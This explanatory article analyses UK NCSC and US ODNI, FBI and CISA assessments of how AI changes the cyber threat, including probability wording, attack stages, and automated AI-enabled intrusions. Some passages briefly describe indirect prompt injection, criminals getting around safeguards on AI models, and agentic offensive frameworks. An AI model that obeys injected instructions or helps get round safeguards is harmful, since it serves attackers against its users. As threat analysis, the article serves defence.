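# How UK and US government cyber agencies assess AI's effect on the cyber threat

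## What the agencies publish and how to read their probability words

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, publishes formal forecasts of how artificial intelligence will change the threat from cyber attacks. The first appeared in January 2024, the second in May 2025 and the third in November 2026. US agencies cover the subject in threat surveys, crime statistics and security advice.

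The best-known sentence in these publications is the NCSC's statement, in the first British forecast, that over two years AI "will almost certainly increase" both the volume and the impact of cyber attacks. "Almost certainly" has a fixed numerical meaning in British intelligence writing, but "increase", "volume" and "impact" do not, so the forecast is much more precise about the likelihood of the change than about its size.

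### The agencies

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government created the NCSC in 2016 by merging parts of GCHQ, MI5 and other bodies. The NCSC says it writes security guidance, helps organisations recover from attacks and serves as the national technical authority for cyber security. Its forecasts are written by a team called NCSC Assessment, which follows rules set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created in 2005. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which houses the post, says the PHIA leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government.

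The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community. It also coordinates the Annual Threat Assessment, a report to Congress on threats of every kind. The ODNI has its own NCSC, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which IC3's *Welcome to the Internet Crime Complaint Center* describes as the central hub for reporting cyber-enabled crime. IC3's *About Us* explains that investigators use the complaints, which come from both people and companies, and that the centre also uses them to produce public warnings. Complaint figures therefore cover only past incidents that victims noticed and reported.

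The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises defenders. It calls itself the operational lead for federal cybersecurity and the national coordinator for protecting critical infrastructure, the systems behind services such as power, water and health care. ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* likens it to the British NCSC, except that CISA answers to the Department of Homeland Security and the NCSC to GCHQ. That difference affects what each can publish. The NCSC both forecasts threats from intelligence and gives practical advice, while the US government divides these jobs among separate agencies.

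### How the NCSC makes an assessment

Analysts at NCSC Assessment combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources to reach key judgements, the headline conclusions of an intelligence assessment. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) describes this method, and NCSC's newest forecast, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), describes it in almost the same words.

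The Common Analytical Standards of PHIA (2025) set out how analysts should get from raw material to a judgement. Analysts should test rival hypotheses against each other, especially when they forecast trends. They should include contrary information if it significantly affects a judgement, and explain any change from earlier assessments. Above all, events should be able to prove a judgement wrong, so PHIA requires a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The 2024 sentence contains all three: the hypothesis that AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, the probability "almost certainly", and a timeframe of two years.

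PHIA also tells analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment for audit, but the public does not get that version. Tech Monitor reported that when the cabinet minister Pat McFadden presented the second forecast in May 2025, he said, "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment". The published texts of 2024 and 2025 cite no evidence for individual judgements. For example, the NCSC wrote in 2024 that threat actors of every type (the people, groups and states behind cyber attacks) were already using AI, but an outsider could not tell whether that was based on intercepted messages or on a security company's report. Readers can examine the reasoning and compare the forecast with later events, but they have to trust the agency about evidence they cannot see.

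### Two scales of probability

Defence Intelligence, which serves the Ministry of Defence, developed the first British probability yardstick in the early 2000s, and the whole UK assessment community now uses an updated form. The yardstick ties phrases to percentage ranges. According to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts use words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a bare "55%" would look too precise. The NCSC applies the yardstick to every assessment, judgement or prediction its assessment team makes.

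The American equivalent is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It also has seven bands, with two interchangeable sets of terms.

| UK term (PHIA) | UK range | US terms (ODNI) | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
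| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely / probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British probability bands have gaps between them, unlike the American ones. Defence Intelligence (2023) explained that the gaps are deliberate, because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. The two scales nearly agree at the top, so "almost certain" means much the same in both countries, but they differ in the middle. If an event has a 40% chance, a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility" and an American analyst should call it "unlikely".

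"Realistic possibility" is probably the easiest British term to misread. On the yardstick it means slightly less likely than not, but in ordinary English it could cover almost anything. "Unlikely" can mislead too. In its Annual Review for 2026, the NCSC called AI "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If "unlikely" carries its yardstick meaning there, it leaves a chance of between a quarter and about a third that AI will fundamentally change those goals, though a casual reader may take the word as a dismissal.

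Announcements and news reports often drop a forecast's probability term. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quoted the NCSC's term for a forecast about AI-powered malware, "highly likely", which means about 80 to 90%. The NCSC's own announcement of the same day, *Cyber chief* (2026), said only that the UK was "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) called such attacks "likely" in its summary, which is a lower band. The Straits Times' headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), used "must expect", which is on neither scale.

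The US directive binds the intelligence community and exempts purely law enforcement information. "Likely" should therefore correspond to a percentage range in the Annual Threat Assessment, but it may have only its everyday meaning in an FBI warning drawn from complaints or in CISA's advice to companies.

Both governments also separate likelihood from confidence, meaning how well supported an estimate is. If you know a coin is fair, you can put heads at 50% with high confidence. You may also say 50% if you suspect the coin is weighted but have no idea which way, but your confidence would be low, and a few trial tosses could change your estimate a great deal. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and the subject's complexity and volatility. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood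 in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

The NCSC's published 2024 and 2025 forecasts give likelihoods but no confidence ratings. The 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, comes closest to giving one with its remark that the field is changing fast and "Technical surprise is likely."

### Direction and size

Suppose a country suffers 1,000 intrusions a year. The statement "AI will almost certainly increase the volume" would be equally true whether AI led to 10 more or 3,000 more, although hardly anyone would notice the first increase and the second would be a crisis.

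Write *V*₁ for the number of attacks in a world where attackers have AI and *V*₀ for the number in the same world without it. The NCSC's judgement about volume is then

P(*V*₁ > *V*₀) ≥ about 95%.

The claim does not specify how large the difference between *V*₁ and *V*₀ is. Any net increase would make it true, so the high probability is easier to justify. A forecast that AI would double the number of attacks would be far more informative, but the same analysts, with the same evidence, might only have been able to call it "likely" or "unlikely". "Almost certainly" therefore expresses how sure the agency was of the direction of change, not how great the danger is.

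Nobody can observe *V*₀ either. Intrusions might fall from 1,000 to 900 because companies repaired their systems, but if they would have fallen to 850 without AI, the judgement would still be correct. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in volume, complexity and impact would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. Such increases are weaker evidence than they sound, since attacks can multiply for reasons unconnected with AI, and recorded attacks can multiply because more victims come forward.

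PHIA's list of what a testable judgement needs doesn't include the size of an effect, so the NCSC broke no rule by leaving it out. The 2024 forecast does give a rough measure of size in a table of "uplift", meaning how much AI increases what an attacker can do or how fast they can do it. From lowest to highest, the levels are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". The NCSC attached no figures to these levels, so the table ranks the gains but doesn't show how many extra attacks would follow from them.

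### Judgements that depend on a condition

Some forecasts are conditional. In 2025 the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would be more exposed to the most capable attackers by 2027, but only assuming "a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations" (protective measures such as installing security fixes).

The 40 to 50% is the chance that critical systems become more vulnerable *if* defenders lag or stand still. The forecast gives no probability that they will. An overall figure also requires the chance of a lag and the chance that systems become more vulnerable even if defenders keep up. As an invented example, if the chance of greater vulnerability is 45% when defenders lag and 10% when they keep up, even odds of a lag give an overall chance of 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 10% = 27.5%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick. With a 90% chance of a lag, the overall chance is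 41.5%, a "realistic possibility" again. So "the NCSC sees a 40 to 50% chance that critical systems will become more vulnerable" misreports the forecast. If defenders do keep pace and the systems hold, the forecast was not wrong, because its condition was not met.

A condition can also cover a whole document. In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC assumed that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", its term for systems advanced enough to transform society, would occur within the two years covered. It added that such a breakthrough could significantly affect malware and attacks on flaws that have no fix. Every judgement in the forecast depends on this assumption, including the one that begins "will almost certainly", but readers don't see it when the press quotes a single sentence.

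### The stages of an attack, and what "volume" and "impact" count

The NCSC's 2024 table divides an attack into five parts. A criminal group that wants to extort money from a hospital would start with reconnaissance, which means researching the target to find ways in. It would look for who works in the accounts department, which of the hospital's machines can be reached from the internet, and what software they run. Next the group would need access. It might send an accounts clerk a false request to reset a password. This is social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information. When it is done by email, it is called phishing.

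The third part is tools, which include malware (hostile software) and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program). If the flaw is a known vulnerability, a fix usually exists, but the hospital may not have installed it. If it is a zero-day, there is no fix yet. A good exploit can let the group in without any email to the clerk, so the order of tools and access can vary. The group then spreads from the first machine to others on the same network (lateral movement) until it reaches the patient records. It copies the data out of the network (exfiltration) and can then threaten to publish it.

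Volume is the number of attacks, and impact is the harm they do. Ten thousand phishing emails stopped by a filter add to volume but do hardly any harm, while a single intrusion can close a hospital's operating theatres. Volume and impact can change separately. The NCSC's incident team handled 430 incidents in one year, according to NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, and 429 in the next, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, but the number the agency classed as "nationally significant" rose from 89 to 204. These figures include only cases that reached the NCSC, whether or not they involved AI, so they don't count every attack on the UK.

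Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 forecast defines volume or impact. The NCSC's 2025 headline judgement uses "frequency and intensity" instead, also without defining them. It is also unclear whether volume includes failed attempts. The 2024 headline refers to "cyber attacks", which could include them, but a line in the table refers to the volume of "successful compromise" of devices and accounts.

The effect of AI depends on which stage of an attack it helps. Better phishing should mainly produce more break-ins, while faster sorting of stolen files should mainly make each break-in worse. The NCSC gave faster sorting as a reason for expecting greater impact. But the next stage can limit the benefit of help at an earlier one. A gang that breaks into 20 networks a month may have enough skilled people to work through only five of them. If AI doubles its break-ins to 40, the gang still extorts five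 victims a month unless AI also speeds up the later work or the gang sells the spare access to someone else.

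## What the NCSC has forecast since 2024, and who it says gains

In January 2024 the NCSC expected novices to make the largest single gain from AI, by writing better phishing messages. By May 2025 its main concern was software flaws, and in November 2026 it described AI as a "force multiplier" for skilled attackers.

### January 2024: phishing and stolen data

The NCSC divided threat actors into three tiers and estimated how much AI would help each tier at each stage of an attack. The top tier includes states with ample resources and high skill in both AI and hacking. The middle tier includes other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to governments, and organised crime groups. The bottom tier includes less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause.

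| Threat actors | Reconnaissance | Social engineering | Tools (malware, exploits) | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Capable states, commercial suppliers, organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Novices | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |

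The only "significant uplift" in the table is for novices in social engineering. The NCSC wrote that generative AI could already hold a convincing exchange with a victim and produce decoy documents without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. A state intelligence service can hire fluent writers, so it has less to gain from this than a novice working in a second language.

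"From low base" means that a large gain can still leave novices far behind. Suppose a novice used to fool one recipient in 1,000 with phishing messages and now fools five, while a state's team has gone from 100 to 150. The novice has improved fivefold and the state by half, but the state's messages still succeed 30 times as often. Novices matter because there are many of them, and the NCSC expected the lower barrier to entry to increase the "volume of successful compromise of devices and accounts".

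The NCSC said AI would "almost certainly" make attacks on the UK more damaging because attackers could analyse stolen data faster and use it to train AI models. A gang that has copied a million files from a law firm may never find the 50 that the firm would pay most to keep private. With a model that summarises documents quickly, the gang could find them, perhaps even before deciding what to copy. The NCSC also expected each successful theft to supply data that would make later operations faster and more precise.

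All three classes have the same rating for exfiltration, so the judgement about impact would hold even if AI gave novices no help. The usual explanation of the 2024 headline is that AI helps the less skilled. This therefore explains much of the expected volume but little of the expected impact. It also tends to combine claims made with different levels of confidence. The NCSC said that novices' better access would "likely" contribute to ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and "likely" is two probability bands below the headline's "almost certainly".

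### Why novices gain in tools

The tools column is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's text. The agency wrote that malware and exploit development, vulnerability research and lateral movement would still rely on human expertise in the near term, and that any limited uplift in these areas would "highly likely be restricted" to threat actors who were already capable. Yet the column lists a "moderate uplift" for novices and only a "minimal" one for organised crime groups, which are already capable.

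The low base may again be part of the explanation, since someone who could not write malware gains more from a mediocre program than a gang with its own programmers does. But that would still be uplift to people who were not already capable, which the text almost rules out.

A better explanation, though the NCSC did not spell it out, is that the text is about making tools and the table is about having them. The NCSC expected the middle class of attackers to pass AI-enabled tools on to novices, and it was "almost certain" that capable groups would sell such tools to anyone willing to pay. On this reading, a gang that sells good malware gains little ability by adding AI to it, while the customer gains a lot without learning anything.

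The ratings are too loose for fine comparisons. In the text, the NCSC predicted "moderate" uplift for most of the middle class of attackers in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration over eighteen months. The table gives two of those three the higher rating of "uplift", over two years. For the top class's tools, the table gives the probability of uplift but not its size. This is because AI could generate malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good exploit data, and the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that the most capable states had collected enough malware to train such a model.

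The forecast's assumption of no breakthrough in transformative AI mattered most for tools, and the 2025 forecast does not repeat it.

### May 2025: flaws in software

In its second forecast, the NCSC judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, which means finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Sixteen months earlier, it had expected AI to bring only limited gains in this work. The change matters to defenders because training staff to recognise suspicious emails does not stop an attacker who gets in through a flaw in the company's web server.

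For known vulnerabilities, the danger lies in a race. When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. If an organisation takes *p* days to install it and attackers take *e* days to build a working exploit, the organisation is exposed for

max(0, *p* − *e*) days.

A hospital that takes 30 days to install a security fix is exposed for 10 days if attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the hospital is exposed for 25. A bank that installs the fix in three days is safe from that exploit in both cases. The NCSC wrote that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to "days", and that AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further.

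The same arithmetic helps to explain the "digital divide" the NCSC expected between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and "a large proportion" that become more vulnerable. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, but the NCSC saw only a "remote chance", at most about 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. It was particularly worried about poorly secured operational technology (computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches) in critical national infrastructure and its suppliers.

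Zero-days require more skill. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers find and exploit them if they could adapt AI models to the task or build their own. It expected only highly capable states to be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, and most other groups to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models.

Novices still gained in this forecast, again "from a low base", in opportunistic information gathering and disruptive attacks. The NCSC said skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and on commercial penetration testing tools, which companies use for authorised attacks on their own systems, and would then sell the result to novices as a service. This fits the interpretation of the 2024 table that novices buy their tools from people who can make them.

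The NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" in the period to 2027. On the yardstick, that means a chance of about 25 to 35%, which is substantial for something that would change so much. The judgement covers only attacks that are both advanced and fully automated, so a simple attack that ran without people would not contradict it, nor would an advanced attack in which a person approved a few important steps. The NCSC expected skilled attackers to stay "in the loop" and to automate parts of the work, such as finding and exploiting flaws or rapidly changing malware to avoid detection.

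The 2025 forecast covers attacks on AI systems, which the first forecast excluded. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a company's AI system will read. If the system can open files or send messages, it may carry out those instructions. Attackers gain opportunities when their victims adopt AI, even if the attackers don't use AI themselves.

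In the body of its 2025 forecast, the NCSC wrote that AI would "highly likely increase the volume and impact of cyber intrusions" to 2027, one probability band below the "almost certainly" it used in 2024. The headline judgement still says that AI will "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective and efficient, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity". Under PHIA's standards, analysts should explain such changes, but the forecast contains no explanation. The wording might differ because the new sentence covers intrusions, while the old one covered cyber attacks in general. It may also be loose drafting, since nothing else in the 2025 text suggests that the agency had become less worried.

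### November 2026: skilled attackers and the forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's third forecast, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers current trends and projections to 2028. The agency published its Annual Review, which has a chapter on AI, in the same month, and the press reported judgements from the review rather than the forecast.

According to the review, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*, AI is "almost certain" to act as a force multiplier for skilled attackers. A force multiplier makes its users more effective, so the term implies that people still run the operations and that the most skilled gain the most. The 2024 table showed novices catching up a little in phishing, but the 2026 judgement suggests that the gap may widen in other kinds of attack.

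The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, reported that the NCSC expects AI to speed up reconnaissance, social engineering, vulnerability discovery and exploit development. These cover both the phishing in the agency's first forecast and the software flaws in its second. Martin reported that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger exists because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

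ABC News summarised this point as AI being more likely to improve existing tactics than to "find brand new vulnerabilities". That wording blurs the difference between new vulnerabilities and new kinds of attack, since attackers can find new flaws with old methods. The same article described how AI had just helped find two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70% of the world's websites. In 2025 the NCSC had contrasted existing techniques with "novel threat vectors", meaning new kinds of attack, but still expected AI to help with zero-days.

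The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 forecasts named no hostile countries, but its Annual Review said it was "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. Constantin reported that the NCSC also considered China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and thought it "highly likely" that China intended to do so.

EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) pointed out that two forecasts about British infrastructure are easy to confuse. The earlier one concerns attackers using AI against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology, meaning old systems still in service. Horne presented it in a speech in June 2026, and *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, summarised the probability as "likely". A parliamentary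 answer on 8 July gave it as "highly likely", which is a full band higher on the yardstick. Either the NCSC raised its estimate within weeks or RUSI's summary left out "highly".

The other forecast concerns ransomware: the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will play a part in an attack of this kind on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. A single case would make it true. If *n* ransomware attacks hit British infrastructure in the period, and each has an independent chance *q* of involving such malware, the chance of at least one case is

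1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

As an invented example, if each of 20 attacks had a 10% chance of involving AI-powered malware, the chance that at least one did would be about 88%, inside the "highly likely" band, although on average only two would. The forecast could therefore be correct even if most ransomware remains conventional.

"AI-powered malware" can also mean either ordinary malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot, or malware that queries an AI model while it runs and uses the answers to determine its next step. The first is far easier to achieve but far harder for an investigator to prove, because finished code may carry no trace of how it was written. The deadline also varies by source. EconoTimes wrote "before 2028", which would mean by the end of 2027, while the NCSC's announcement allowed two years from November 2026.

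Horne made a more urgent prediction when he launched the review. He saw a "real prospect" that cyber incidents would increase on an "unprecedented" scale within months. "Real prospect" isn't a term on the yardstick, so it has no defined percentage, and no one could test whether the increase was "unprecedented" without an agreed count of incidents.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The NCSC's publications from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In September Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in a blog post that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". In November the Annual Review said that defenders had the "structural advantage" and would keep it.

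*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes Chismon's argument, which begins with feedback. An attacker's software can detect success because the exploit works or the malware contacts its operator. Automated tools handle such clear signals well because they can try something, fail and try again. Defenders often lack such a signal. After a quiet night on a network, they may not know whether a new firewall rule stopped an intruder or there was no intruder.

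Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but defenders work on live systems, where a faulty fix can cut off remote staff and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. This human review removes much of the speed that makes AI useful.

The Annual Review argues that control of the network can give defenders an advantage. They "own or operate the environment", so they can install monitoring, change the system and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour on it. An intruder has to find out how the network works while trying not to set off an alarm. The NCSC added that the advantage "is not a given" and that realising it would take clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

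Both arguments start from the fact that defenders run the systems. Defenders can therefore make changes that an attacker cannot, but they also bear the consequences when a change goes wrong. The two positions are compatible if the review describes what defenders could achieve and Chismon describes what they can safely do now. He wrote that organisations could not yet rely on agentic defence, in which AI agents take protective action themselves, and should go on improving their security "the traditional way". The review's word "remain" is harder to reconcile with this, since it implies that defenders are already ahead.

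Chismon's objections apply to some defensive work more than others. A company that searches its own software for flaws gets a clear signal, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real, and it can search a copy, where a crash does no harm. In a British government trial called Project DROMOS, frontier AI systems found "hundreds of potential security issues" in live government environments, according to Martin's report on the Annual Review. Someone then has to confirm each issue and fix it without breaking anything, and the objections do apply to that work.

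The NCSC's framework for deciding which defensive actions to automate rates each action's risk by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon recommended starting with low-risk tasks, such as having AI summarise threat reports for an analyst. Letting AI rewrite a hospital's firewall rules could do great damage. Defenders' ability to use their structural advantage therefore depends largely on how many valuable actions they can make predictable and easy to undo, and Chismon acknowledged that this problem is unsolved.

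The problem is still unsolved, but the government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. These agents will initially detect and block attacks, and blocking is the kind of live action that Chismon thought would be difficult to automate safely. The NCSC has also continued to warn about AI's use in attacks, most recently in a blog post of 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

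### What changed across the three forecasts

The NCSC's shift from novices to skilled operators as the main beneficiaries is partly a change of emphasis. In 2024 it already considered highly capable states "almost certainly best placed" to use AI in advanced operations, and in 2025 it still expected novices to benefit. The larger change was in what AI could do. Once the main concern became finding and exploiting software flaws, people who already had those skills stood to gain the most.

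| | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 (Annual Review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | All classes; novices most in social engineering, leading states most in advanced operations | Leading states most; skilled criminals, who sell tools to novices | Skilled attackers above all; China best placed against critical infrastructure |
| Main mechanism | Better phishing; faster analysis of stolen data | Vulnerability research and exploit development | Faster discovery and exploitation of long-standing weaknesses |
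| Degree of automation | Advanced work relies on human expertise | Parts of an attack; full automation of advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 | AI multiplies what skilled people can do |
| Probability word | "Almost certainly" more volume and impact | "Almost certainly" more effective intrusions; "highly likely" more volume and impact | "Almost certain" force multiplier; "highly likely" more speed, scale and efficiency |

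## What the ODNI, the FBI and CISA have said

US agencies have published little about the idea that AI mainly helps less-skilled attackers, which is the usual explanation of the NCSC's 2024 headline. Their clearest endorsement of it is half a sentence in a statement that CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, signed with the NCSC and other allies in June 2026.

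### Three Annual Threat Assessments

In the ODNI's yearly report, AI's effect on cyber attacks has to compete for space with terrorism, drug trafficking and missiles.

| Edition | What AI would do | Who would use it | Probability word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Produce "AI-generated computer viruses" | Nobody named | None |
| March 2025 | "Enable attack networks" | The Chinese military | "Probably" (55–80%) |
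| March 2026 (Director's statement) | Accelerate existing cyber threats | Hostile states and ransomware groups | "Likely" (55–80%) |

The 2024 edition listed computer viruses among the possible unintended consequences of AI, alongside misinformation and new chemical weapons. It also described less-skilled criminals entering the ransomware trade, but didn't attribute this to AI. US analysts attributed the lower "technical bar for entry" to cheap, anonymous online infrastructure and to the profits of ransomware, which had encouraged criminals to specialise. This is compatible with the NCSC's view, since a novice can rent both the infrastructure and an AI tool from more capable criminals. But it means a later rise in ransomware attacks by newcomers would not, by itself, show that AI was responsible.

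The ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) links AI to network attacks only once, in saying that the Chinese military "probably plans" to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Three of the four planned uses are forms of deception, such as fake news and false personas. The fourth is to "enable attack networks", a phrase the ODNI did not explain. The ODNI judged that the plan probably exists, but did not estimate how likely it was to succeed or how much damage it would do.

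That edition does not mention AI in its passages on Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hacking or on cyber crime. As far as the text shows, the attackers in those passages did a good deal of harm without it. Chinese hackers had gained access to US critical infrastructure for use in a crisis, in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon. Ransomware criminals had attacked the largest processor of US health care payments, which forced some ambulances to take patients to other hospitals. The edition focused on the most serious threats of the following year, so the omission does not show that US analysts thought AI unimportant. The NCSC's forecast two months later covered only AI and looked ahead to 2027.

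AI became more prominent in the ODNI's 2026 threat assessment. The previous edition had treated technology country by country, but Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, listed "technological challenges" as one of the new report's three main parts. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI a major subtheme and noted that the ODNI had covered the use of AI in combat and economic competition but not in disinformation. In 2025, disinformation made up much of what the ODNI wrote about hostile uses of AI.

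As Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2026 edition to the Senate intelligence committee. She began the cyber passage of her speech, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), by saying that she expected China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups to keep breaking into American networks to gain intelligence, money and the ability to cause disruption later. She then said AI "will likely accelerate these threats". The words "will likely accelerate" also appear in the prepared text that accompanied ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

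"Likely" is weaker than the NCSC's "almost certainly", but the two judgements concern different things. The NCSC forecast more attacks and greater harm, while Gabbard forecast acceleration and said that both attackers and defenders would use AI to improve their "speed and effectiveness". Faster attacks may not mean more attacks, because a gang that robs a network in a day instead of a week may not use the spare time to attack more victims. The difference in wording is therefore poor evidence that American analysts were less worried than British ones.

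Gabbard gave one example, from August 2025, in which attackers used an AI tool to steal data and extort money from government bodies, health care organisations, emergency services and religious institutions in several countries. She did not name the attackers or the tool. She also did not say how skilled the attackers were, so her account does not show whether AI helped novices or experts. She said that ransomware groups were moving to faster, high-volume attacks, but she did not link this shift to AI.

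The National Interest (2026) praised the report's cyber analysis but complained that it hedged on specific hostile operations already under way. The report's evidence about AI is similarly limited, since its judgement about four states and an entire criminal industry rests on a single anonymous case.

### AI in the FBI's complaint figures

The FBI has published figures on AI-related crime, though they mostly concern fraud. The report on 2025 by IC3 (2026), the bureau's complaint centre, has a section on AI, which SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) described as the first in the centre's 25-year history. IC3 logged 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. It received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and total losses were $20.877 billion. AI-related cases therefore accounted for 2.2%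 of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. This does not mean that AI doubles a fraudster's takings, because most of the AI losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that these scams made up $632 million of the AI losses, or about 71%. Investment scams of all kinds, including those without AI, cost victims $8.6 billion. For all other crimes combined, AI-related losses were about $261 million out of $12.3 billion, or 2.1%.

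These figures depend on what victims notice, and the recipient of a fluent message usually can't tell whether it came from a chatbot or a criminal who writes well. The FBI acknowledged that its AI figures might be too low, and SecureWorld called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". But victims may also blame AI wrongly, for example by mistaking a skilled impersonator for a cloned voice. The figures don't show a trend either, because IC3 had not published such a section before. Even a large rise in the next report could come partly from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

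KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the FBI's examples of AI use, which include fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos. A criminal who imitates a grandson's voice to ask for bail money doesn't need to break into a computer system. The NCSC's forecasts are mainly about such intrusions, so the American losses can't confirm them directly. The losses do lend some support to the 2024 forecast's expectation that AI would make social engineering more convincing, but they don't show whether the fraudsters were novices.

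IC3's data would be weighted towards fraud even if AI were transforming network intrusion. HSToday reported about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud, with losses above $17.7 billion, roughly 85% of total losses. People who lose their savings know about it and have a reason to complain, whereas a company whose files a foreign intelligence service has copied may not know for years, and may have no obvious financial loss to report when it finds out.

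### Automated intrusions in the autumn of 2026

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had conducted AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October. The targets were in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order from the Trump administration requires the term. In AI research, "superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than any human, and the FBI did not claim that the attackers' tools were that capable.

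The FBI's main example is ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing tool. It is an agentic offensive framework, meaning software that lets AI agents carry out steps of an attack. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarised a report by The Hacker News, attackers began to abuse ARTEX within weeks of its release in July, and the FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. In the December notice, the FBI extended the warning to all such frameworks.

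The FBI described how these attacks look from the victim's side. The software sends a rapid burst of requests to find which of an organisation's systems can be reached from the internet. It probes login pages, tries passwords and uses any that work. When a request fails, the software quickly changes it and tries again. Chismon thought attackers were well placed for this kind of work because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails.

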